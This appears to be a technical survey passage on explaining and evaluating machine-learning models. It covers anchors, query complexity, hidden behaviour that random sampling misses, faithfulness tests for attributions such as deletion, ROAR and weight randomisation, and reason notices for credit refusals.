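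The search starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. To save queries, it keeps sampling the rule with the highest estimated precision and the strongest alternative until one is clearly better. Ribeiro and colleagues keep the ten best candidates at each step and finally choose the anchor with the greatest coverage.

Some anchors reveal a shortcut. For one photograph, a question-answering system answered "dog" to almost any question beginning with "What", including a nonsensical one about a toenail in a flowchart. Anchors become long near a decision boundary. One income prediction with a probability of 0.57 needed nine conditions, which described little beyond that one person. In simulations with three tabular datasets, users who applied anchors only where the conditions held predicted the model correctly at least 93% of the time, but the average anchor covered only 1% to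 29% of test cases.

### How many samples does a precision estimate need?

For one rule, the explainer draws n random inputs that meet its conditions and counts how often the decision stays the same. By Hoeffding's inequality, the estimate is within ε of the true precision with probability at least 1 − δ if

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

Here δ is the permitted chance that the error exceeds the chosen limit. At 95% confidence, keeping the error to at most 0.05 requires 738 samples, and keeping it to at most 0.01 requires 18,445.

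The formula does not include the number of features, and it holds however abruptly the model's output changes. By contrast, the work required for the sensitivity test grew exponentially with the number of features. Precision is an average, which random samples estimate well, whereas the sensitivity test has to find a reaction that may occur in only a tiny part of the input space.

The figure of 738 applies to a rule chosen before sampling. If the explainer compares 1,000 rules and picks the one that looks best, some may look good by luck. For all 1,000 estimates to be accurate at once with 95% confidence, the explainer needs 2,120 samples for each rule under the same inequality.

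### Finding a small sufficient set

Testing a rule is easier than finding a short one. Suppose a model approves an applicant if and only if two yes-or-no features differ. The two features together determine every decision, but either one alone leaves the chance of approval at one half. A search that adds whichever condition raises precision most therefore gains no precision by adding either feature first. *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* (Blanc, Lange and Tan, 2021) shows that the greedy search behind anchors can return nearly all the features when two would be enough on average.

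Their alternative chooses the feature that, once fixed, makes the output least sensitive to random changes in the others. In the example, this immediately favours one of the two relevant features. The number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of features, the average size of the smallest exact sets, and the required accuracy. But the guarantee applies to most inputs, not all, and it assumes yes-or-no features that are independent and equally likely to take either value, which is rarely true of real data.

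Sets of features that always fix the decision are harder to find. Without assumptions about the model, confirming such a set requires querying every combination of values for the remaining features. For a monotone model, one query is enough, with each remaining feature set to its least favourable value. Angluin's 1988 algorithm uses this to discard unnecessary features one by one, in at most d queries.

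*The Query Complexity of Certification* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2022) reduces the dependence on d. If every decision of a monotone model has a sufficient set of at most k features, the paper's algorithm finds one using a number of queries proportional to k⁸ · log d. For k = 5, k⁸ is 390,625, so with 1,000 features Angluin's algorithm probably needs fewer queries. The paper also proves that for arbitrary models, the number of queries must grow at least as fast as 2^k.

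Allowing exceptions can make the set of features much smaller. One feature may be enough to determine 99% of the decisions, even when determining all of them takes every feature. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025) notes that this difference in size can be arbitrarily large, and cites a suggestion that people struggle with explanations of more than nine features.

But exceptions complicate the search, because adding a feature can lower precision. Suppose a lender refuses only people who have a loan and no job, and the four combinations are equally common. For an approved applicant with both a loan and a job, the empty rule has a precision of 3/4. Adding "has a loan" lowers it to 1/2, and then adding "has a job" raises it to 1. According to *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026), such drops make it NP-hard, even for decision trees, to find a probabilistic set with no smaller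 qualifying set inside it.

The problem remains hard even with access to the weights. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) proves that for ReLU networks it is NP-hard even to get within a factor of about √d of the smallest probabilistic set. These are worst-case results, so a search may still find short rules for many models, but it cannot guarantee that they are the shortest.

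### Behaviour that random queries miss

Suppose a model behaves differently in a region that contains one in a million of the inputs an explainer samples. The probability that 100,000 independent queries all miss it is

(1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ 0.90.

A 95% chance of finding the region requires about three million queries. If 100,000 queries reveal nothing unusual, the explainer can conclude with 95% confidence only that the region's probability is below about 0.00003. A system that receives a million requests a day from the same distribution could still get up to about 30 a day that fall in the region. Attackers who know where the region is can send such inputs at any time.

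Gradients taken elsewhere need not point to the region. The function

f(x) = x + max(0, 1 − 2,000,000 · |x − 0.7|)

rises by an extra 1 at x = 0.7, but the bump is only one millionth wide. Everywhere outside it, the output is x and the slope is 1, exactly as if the bump did not exist. A counterfactual search would have no slope to follow towards it. An anchor could cover it and still have an estimated precision of 1.

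Whether a directed search helps depends on how the model's output changes as the input gets closer to the region. Suppose unusual behaviour requires one particular combination of 20 yes-or-no features, out of about a million possible combinations. If the score rises with every correct feature, an explainer can find the combination in 21 queries by changing one feature at a time. If the output changes only when the combination is complete, the explainer has to try combinations until one works, which takes about half a million queries on average. Someone who already suspects a particular combination can test it with one query.

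## How can an explanation be checked?

An explainer can test a counterfactual or an anchor with further queries, because each predicts particular outputs. An attribution is harder to test, because a score of 0.4 for income predicts nothing until someone decides how the output should change when income does. Researchers have made that decision in many ways, and some of their checks need only queries, while others need a second model, a model whose workings are known, or a group of people.

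### Removing the top features

The most common checks are the deletion and insertion tests that Kavak and Wachinger used. Let v(S) again be the output with only the features in S on, and let Sₖ contain the k features with the highest scores. Then

deletion score = average of v(D without Sₖ) over k,

insertion score = average of v(Sₖ) over k.

A good ranking gives a low deletion score and a high insertion score. For text, DeYoung and colleagues proposed in 2020 to test a single selected set R:

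comprehensiveness = v(D) − v(D without R),

sufficiency = v(D) − v(R).

High comprehensiveness means that the output drops when R is missing. A sufficiency close to zero means that R alone keeps the output up.

These four checks use only the order of the scores. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare comprehensiveness and sufficiency with infidelity, a 2019 measure by Yeh and colleagues that also tests the scores' sizes. The explainer subtracts a random perturbation I from the input, uses the scores φ to predict the change in output, and averages the squared error:

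infidelity = E[ ( φ · I − [f(x) − f(x − I)] )² ].

The choice of perturbation largely determines which attribution does best. For the product example x1 · x2² at (1, 1), with the baseline (0, 0), the infidelities are:

| Attribution | One random feature off | Both features off | Very small noise, in units of σ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (1, 2) | 0.50 | 4 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients (1/3, 2/3) | 0.28 | 0 | 2.2 |
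| Leave-one-out (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value (1/2, 1/2) | 0.25 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Nonsense (10, −9) | 90.5 | 0 | 202 |

Leave-one-out scores perfectly on a test that removes one feature, as does the gradient on a test that makes tiny changes. A test that switches both features off checks only completeness, so the nonsensical attribution passes it.

Deletion and insertion scores are easier to interpret when compared with those of a random ranking. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) applied SHAP to 30 sales series and removed positions in order of their scores. On average, this order beat a random one by 0.217 on the deletion test and 0.271 on the insertion test. SHAP draws its background data at random, so the study repeated the tests with five random seeds. Both differences were statistically significant each time.

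SHAP also failed such a comparison in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025), where its average insertion score over several datasets was below a random ranking's. The paper promotes a competing method. It also fills in removed features with Gaussian noise, so the result may not hold for other ways of filling them in.

Repeating an explanation with new random samples tests its stability but not its accuracy, since a method that returned the same scores for every input would be perfectly stable.

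### What replaces a removed feature

*Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that the ranking of attribution methods on deletion and insertion tests is highly sensitive to the values that replace removed features. For example, if f = 3x1 + 2x2 is evaluated at (1, 1) and removed features are set to 0, removing x1 lowers the output by 3 and removing x2 lowers it by 2, so removing x1 first gives the better deletion score. If x1 is set to 0.5 instead, removing it lowers the output by only 1.5, so removing x2 first gives the better score.

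Filling in the removed parts of an input can also confuse the model, regardless of how the explanation ranked those parts. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of an image classifier fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information was still there, and the original network had failed mainly because it had never seen such images.

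A bad attribution can look good if features are removed without retraining the model. Hooker and colleagues generated data with 16 features, only four of them informative, and ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the uninformative ones first. Removing features in that order still lowered the original model's accuracy quickly. When they retrained the model after each removal, accuracy held until all 12 uninformative features were gone.

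This problem matters more for recent methods because they optimise the test score itself. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) searches for attributions with the largest difference between the insertion and deletion scores, and uses two kinds of filling to see how much the results depend on that choice. Such a search may find pixels whose replacement happens to disrupt the network, much as a counterfactual search can find an adversarial example. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) also optimises the insertion score, then examines the hidden computation that produces it. A high score shows that the retained pixels are enough to raise the network's confidence, but the network may process them differently from the full image.

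Language models need other adjustments. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) removes 5% of the tokens at a time and records whether the predicted class flips. The paper notes that if the test used changes in probability instead, leave-one-out, which scores each token by the effect of zeroing it, should in theory do best, but this is true only if the tokens do not interact. For min(1, x1 + x2) + 0.1 · x3 at (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of zeros, leave-one-out ranks x3 first, yet removing x1 and x2 first gives a much better deletion score (0.575 against 0.775, where lower is better).

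Another solution is to train the model on inputs with missing parts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a Guide Labs language model that learns to reconstruct text with masked tokens. A masked token is therefore a familiar input to the model and means "no information at this position". This makes removal tests more trustworthy for models trained this way, but it doesn't help explain ordinary models.

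### Randomising the weights

An explanation of a trained network should change if someone destroys what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on three kinds of network, including the image classifier Inception v3. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, working from the output towards the input, and compared each new saliency map with the original.

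Plain gradients and Grad-CAM, which uses a network's last convolutional layer, changed substantially when the network's weights were randomized. Guided Backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero as they pass back through the network, hardly changed even when every weight was random. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a filter that needs no model. Because Guided Backpropagation uses more than outputs and input gradients, its failure is not evidence against methods that use only those.

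In the maps from Integrated Gradients (IG) and gradient times input, the outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. The absolute values of the scores also kept much of their original order. But the correlation between the original and new signed scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

Multiplying by the input can produce this pattern. Suppose 80% of an image's pixels are black, the baseline is black, and two unrelated networks give the other pixels random scores. Both maps are zero on the black pixels, so the rank correlation between their absolute scores is about 0.98, while the correlation between their signed scores is zero on average. A viewer would see the same shape in both maps, but that shape comes only from the image.

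In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels. The networks memorised the labels, reaching over 95% accuracy on the training images but only chance accuracy on new ones. Their gradient and SmoothGrad maps differed substantially from those of normally trained networks. Their IG maps of handwritten digits differed mainly in sign and still showed the digit, so an analyst could have mistaken them for legitimate explanations.

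*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method it tested that leaves the gradients unmodified was sensitive to random weights, but the results depended on how those weights were drawn. Passing this test is weak evidence for a method, because random noise that changed with the weights would pass too.

A newer version of the test compares effects on decisions instead of how the maps look. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (Afifi, 2026) applies it to networks that plan delivery routes. The test perturbs the location with the highest score and records how often the network's next choice changes, both for the trained network and for a copy with random weights. If the two rates are nearly equal, the explanation does not depend on what the network learned.

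### Retraining without the top features

Hooker and colleagues built their retraining experiment into a benchmark called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It replaces the pixels that an attribution method scores highest in every training and test image with the average colour, trains a new network from scratch, and measures its accuracy. A larger drop in accuracy counts as evidence of a better attribution. They tested 18 methods on three image datasets and trained five networks on each of 540 modified datasets, or 2,700 networks in all.

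Plain gradients, IG and Guided Backpropagation did worse than random removal on every dataset and at every level of removal. SmoothGrad did not beat random removal. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance.

A drop in accuracy shows that the removed pixels held information about the label that the retrained network could not find elsewhere, but it doesn't directly show what the original network used. If two features always have the same value and the original network uses only the first, an attribution to the first is right, yet removing that feature doesn't lower the accuracy of a retrained network, which can use the second. The shape of the removed area can also reveal the label, because the retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels, as Srinivas and Fleuret point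 out. For example, if an attribution marks exactly the pixels of a handwritten 7, removing them leaves a hole in the shape of a 7.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023, revised 2026) shows that an attribution map's ROAR score can improve without the map gaining any information about the model. Song, Cha and Seo blurred existing maps, which cannot add information about the model because blurring uses only the map itself. Blurring still improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and the average score on ROAD, a variant designed to reduce such problems, in 78 of 81.

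The likely reason is that blurred maps remove connected areas. In photographs, neighbouring pixels can often make up for a single missing pixel, but not for a whole missing region. On a dataset of bird photographs, a retrained network reached 71% accuracy after a random half of the pixels was removed, but only 28% after one random rectangle of the same area was removed. Neither choice used information about the model. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad may have benefited from this too, since Hooker and colleagues observed that both seemed to remove whole objects.

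Song and colleagues also prove that a better ROAR score can come with a complete loss of information about the model. In their example, two features are independent coin flips, and the label equals the first. An attribution that points to feature 1 for some models and feature 2 for others shows how the models differ. But when it points to feature 2, the label can still be predicted from feature 1 after feature 2 is removed. An attribution that always points to feature 1 gets a better score, even though it is the same for every model.

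### Do input gradients mark the right features?

In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) used both retraining and images in which they knew which part mattered. They first trained one network on images that kept only the pixels with the largest gradients, and another on images that kept only those with the smallest. If large gradients mark useful pixels, the first network should be more accurate.

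For ordinary deep networks on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, large gradients marked the less useful pixels whenever the images kept less than 40% of their pixels. Gradients from simpler networks did better on pictures of house numbers, but no better than random on pictures of clothing. For networks trained to resist adversarial changes, large gradients marked the more useful pixels on all four datasets.

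Retraining tests measure information in the data, so Shah and colleagues then built images from two blocks stacked in random order. One block held a handwritten 0 or 1, which determined the label, and the other always held the same meaningless pattern. The networks were 99.99% accurate, and their predictions almost never changed when the researchers blanked the pattern. But the gradients highlighted both blocks. When the digit was always at the top, the gradients highlighted only the digit.

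Feature leakage occurs when the gradient for one image also marks places where the digit appears in other images. A proof shows that it can occur in a simplified setting with ten features, where one of the first five is +1 or −1, which gives the label, and the rest are zero. If training an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer converges, it reaches a certain kind of solution, and at least one solution of that kind has a gradient of the same size on all of the first five features. In experiments, ordinary networks also showed feature leakage, while the gradients of robust networks highlighted only the nonzero feature.

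In this simplified case, the gradient correctly measures sensitivity, since a small change in any of the five features would affect the output equally. But it doesn't show which features produced this prediction. Gradient times input would credit only the nonzero feature. This remedy is less certain for the block images, because the meaningless pattern isn't black.

### Models with a known answer

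Planted features are a valid check only if the trained model uses them. *XAI-Units* (2025) points out that knowing how the data was generated does not guarantee knowing what an imperfect model learned from it. It therefore uses handmade models as well, so that the correct behaviour is known in advance. The lender's rule is a model of this kind. However, a method that works on small handmade models may fail on a large trained one.

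Other recent benchmarks control the data and train the model as usual. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places six kinds of geometric shape on crowded *Where's Waldo?* backgrounds. Because the backgrounds do not help to predict the shape, the benchmark counts any credit an explanation gives them as an error. This assumes that the network ignores the backgrounds, which is reasonable if the network is accurate, but Shah and colleagues' test of blanking the irrelevant part would help to check it.

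Even when the function is known, someone has to define the true attribution. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) tests attributions on simulated data with 20 features, of which at least 14 are pure noise. For a linear function, each feature's reference score is its weight times its distance from the average. For nonlinear functions, the reference score is gradient times input, computed on the function that generated the data. The paper's own method is a filtered version of gradient times input, so this definition may favour that method over Shapley values. The benchmark is stronger evidence about whether methods ignore noise features than about how they should divide credit among the others. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) instead defines importance by intervening on features or groups of features, which suits questions about the effect of removing them.

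### Do explanations help people?

An accurate attribution is of little use if people misread it. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) tests how an explanation's correctness affects people's understanding of a model. It uses artificial time series, which let the researchers vary how correct the explanations are. Participants see the explanations and then predict the model's output. This is a better measure than asking whether they feel they understand the model, since people often overestimate their understanding.

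Finding a fault is harder than predicting an output, because the user may not know what to look for. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) trained models on images with deliberately added signals that predicted the label. Its user study randomly assigned practitioners to two groups and told only one that there might be such signals. The paper concludes that explanations can reveal a model's reliance on a visible signal if the user already knows about it, but that the tested methods could not reliably reveal an unknown one. Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments on spurious features support the same conclusion.

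*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disagrees in part, arguing that some explanations may be effective for finding unknown spurious correlations, and proposes a score for comparing explanation methods at this task. The two views are compatible, because the explanations of a sound model and a faulty one can differ measurably even if someone who sees only one of the explanations cannot notice the difference.

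Study designs have since moved closer to practical work. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) gives participants a model of bicycle demand that has known weaknesses because it was trained on incomplete data. Participants make their own predictions, answer questions about the model's behaviour, and pick the range of a feature in which the model is most wrong. The correct range is the one where the model differs most from a model trained on all the data.

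*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) calculates how much an explanation could improve an ideal user's decisions beyond the information people already have. It reanalyses experiments in which people judged the sentiment of reviews with help from a model. Nearly all the explanations added almost nothing to what people could already do, so the calculation would have predicted that they would not help. The paper also covers a study of deceptive texts that compared words highlighted by LIME with words highlighted at random. This kind of control can show whether people benefit from the content of an explanation or merely from seeing some words marked.

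### When methods agree or disagree

People who cannot run these checks often compare several methods. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed data scientists and found that 84% had encountered conflicting explanations in their daily work. Conflicting explanations can all be correct, as the five answers for the product example show.

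Agreement between methods is not strong evidence that an explanation is accurate, because methods often share assumptions. For min(1, x1 + x2) at x1 = x2 = 1, the gradient and leave-one-out both return (0, 0), even though setting both features to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. For a linear model with a baseline of zero, IG, gradient times input and Shapley values are always identical, so their agreement adds no evidence.

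*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (October 2026) compared attribution methods on the internal features of GPT-2 Small, a language model that is tiny by current standards. Attributions from different methods had rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with each other. SHAP scores had a correlation of only about 0.26 to 0.28 with the size of the effect of changing a feature, and no significant correlation with the direction of the effect. However, the attributions explained a separate small classifier that predicted sentiment from the features, while the interventions changed the language model's own output. The weak correlation may therefore be partly due to differences between the two models rather than to SHAP.

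### Why good checks can conflict

In the saturating example at (1, 1), selecting feature 1 alone scores perfectly on sufficiency, because the output stays at 1 when feature 2 is removed. The same selection fails completely on comprehensiveness, because the output also stays at 1 when feature 1 is removed. In the product example, selecting feature 1 alone fails on sufficiency and scores perfectly on comprehensiveness. The two checks test different claims about the model, so more precise measurement would not make them agree.

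Similar conflicts between measures occur in larger experiments. In Kavak and Wachinger's comparison of 15 methods, maps that barely changed with the class could still locate objects well. Shanklin and colleagues construct a model with four features and three attributions for which a different attribution scores best on each of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

They explain such conflicts by splitting a criterion into three parts. The comparisons determine which altered inputs the test uses. The assessment determines which response of the model counts in the explanation's favour. The aggregation combines the assessments into one number. They rewrite eight existing criteria in this form, including these five:

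| Criterion | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random perturbations of the input | Squared error of the predicted change, with a minus sign | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features at the baseline | Drop in output, paired with the sum of the set's scores | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Selected features removed | Drop in output | One value |
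| Sufficiency | Only selected features kept | Output kept, relative to the original | One value |
| Insertion | Top k features kept, for each k | Output | Mean |

Each version ranks explanations exactly as the original criterion does. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the criteria all require an explanation to describe the model's behaviour accurately, but that this general idea of faithfulness does not specify what the explanation claims. That has to be decided from the explanation's intended use. Their scheme covers only tests that query a fixed model, so it excludes ROAR, and it does not by itself determine which criterion to use.

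### Reasons for refusing credit

Shanklin and colleagues apply the scheme to a case where the law limits the choice. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant its principal reasons. They report that this duty still stood in 2026, although in 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had withdrawn its 2022 guidance that the duty applies fully to complex algorithms. A final rule in April 2026 removed the "effects test", a way of establishing discrimination from a practice's effects, from the regulation on equal credit. The rule kept the duty to give reasons and the ban on treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic. Under the official interpretation, the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

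The interpretation does not require a particular method for choosing the reasons. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed comparing the applicant with an approved reference applicant, computing Shapley values for groups of related features, and naming the groups with the largest contributions. Shanklin and colleagues show that this method ranks possible notices in exactly the same order as a version of faithfulness correlation, which reveals the method's hidden choices.

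One choice that affects the explanation is the reference applicant. The simple lender refuses the applicant at (0, 1). Low income is the only reason when the reference is an approved applicant at (0.5, 1), but debt is the larger reason when the reference is an approved applicant at (0.2, 0.2). Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference close to the approval boundary, because the notice should tell applicants where they fell short of approval. One of the official examples supports this, since it compares applicants with people who scored at or slightly above the passing mark. The bank researchers' method allows such a reference, but their illustration uses a much stronger applicant.

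How to treat interactions is harder to settle. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally between the two interacting factors, so a notice that gives two reasons names missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either interacting factor alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the lender's record of credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

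If a lender's notice is meant to help people find errors or improve their applications, the lender should test it by changing one factor at a time and recalculating the decision. But if a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place and the test misses its effect, so the lender must also test changing both together.
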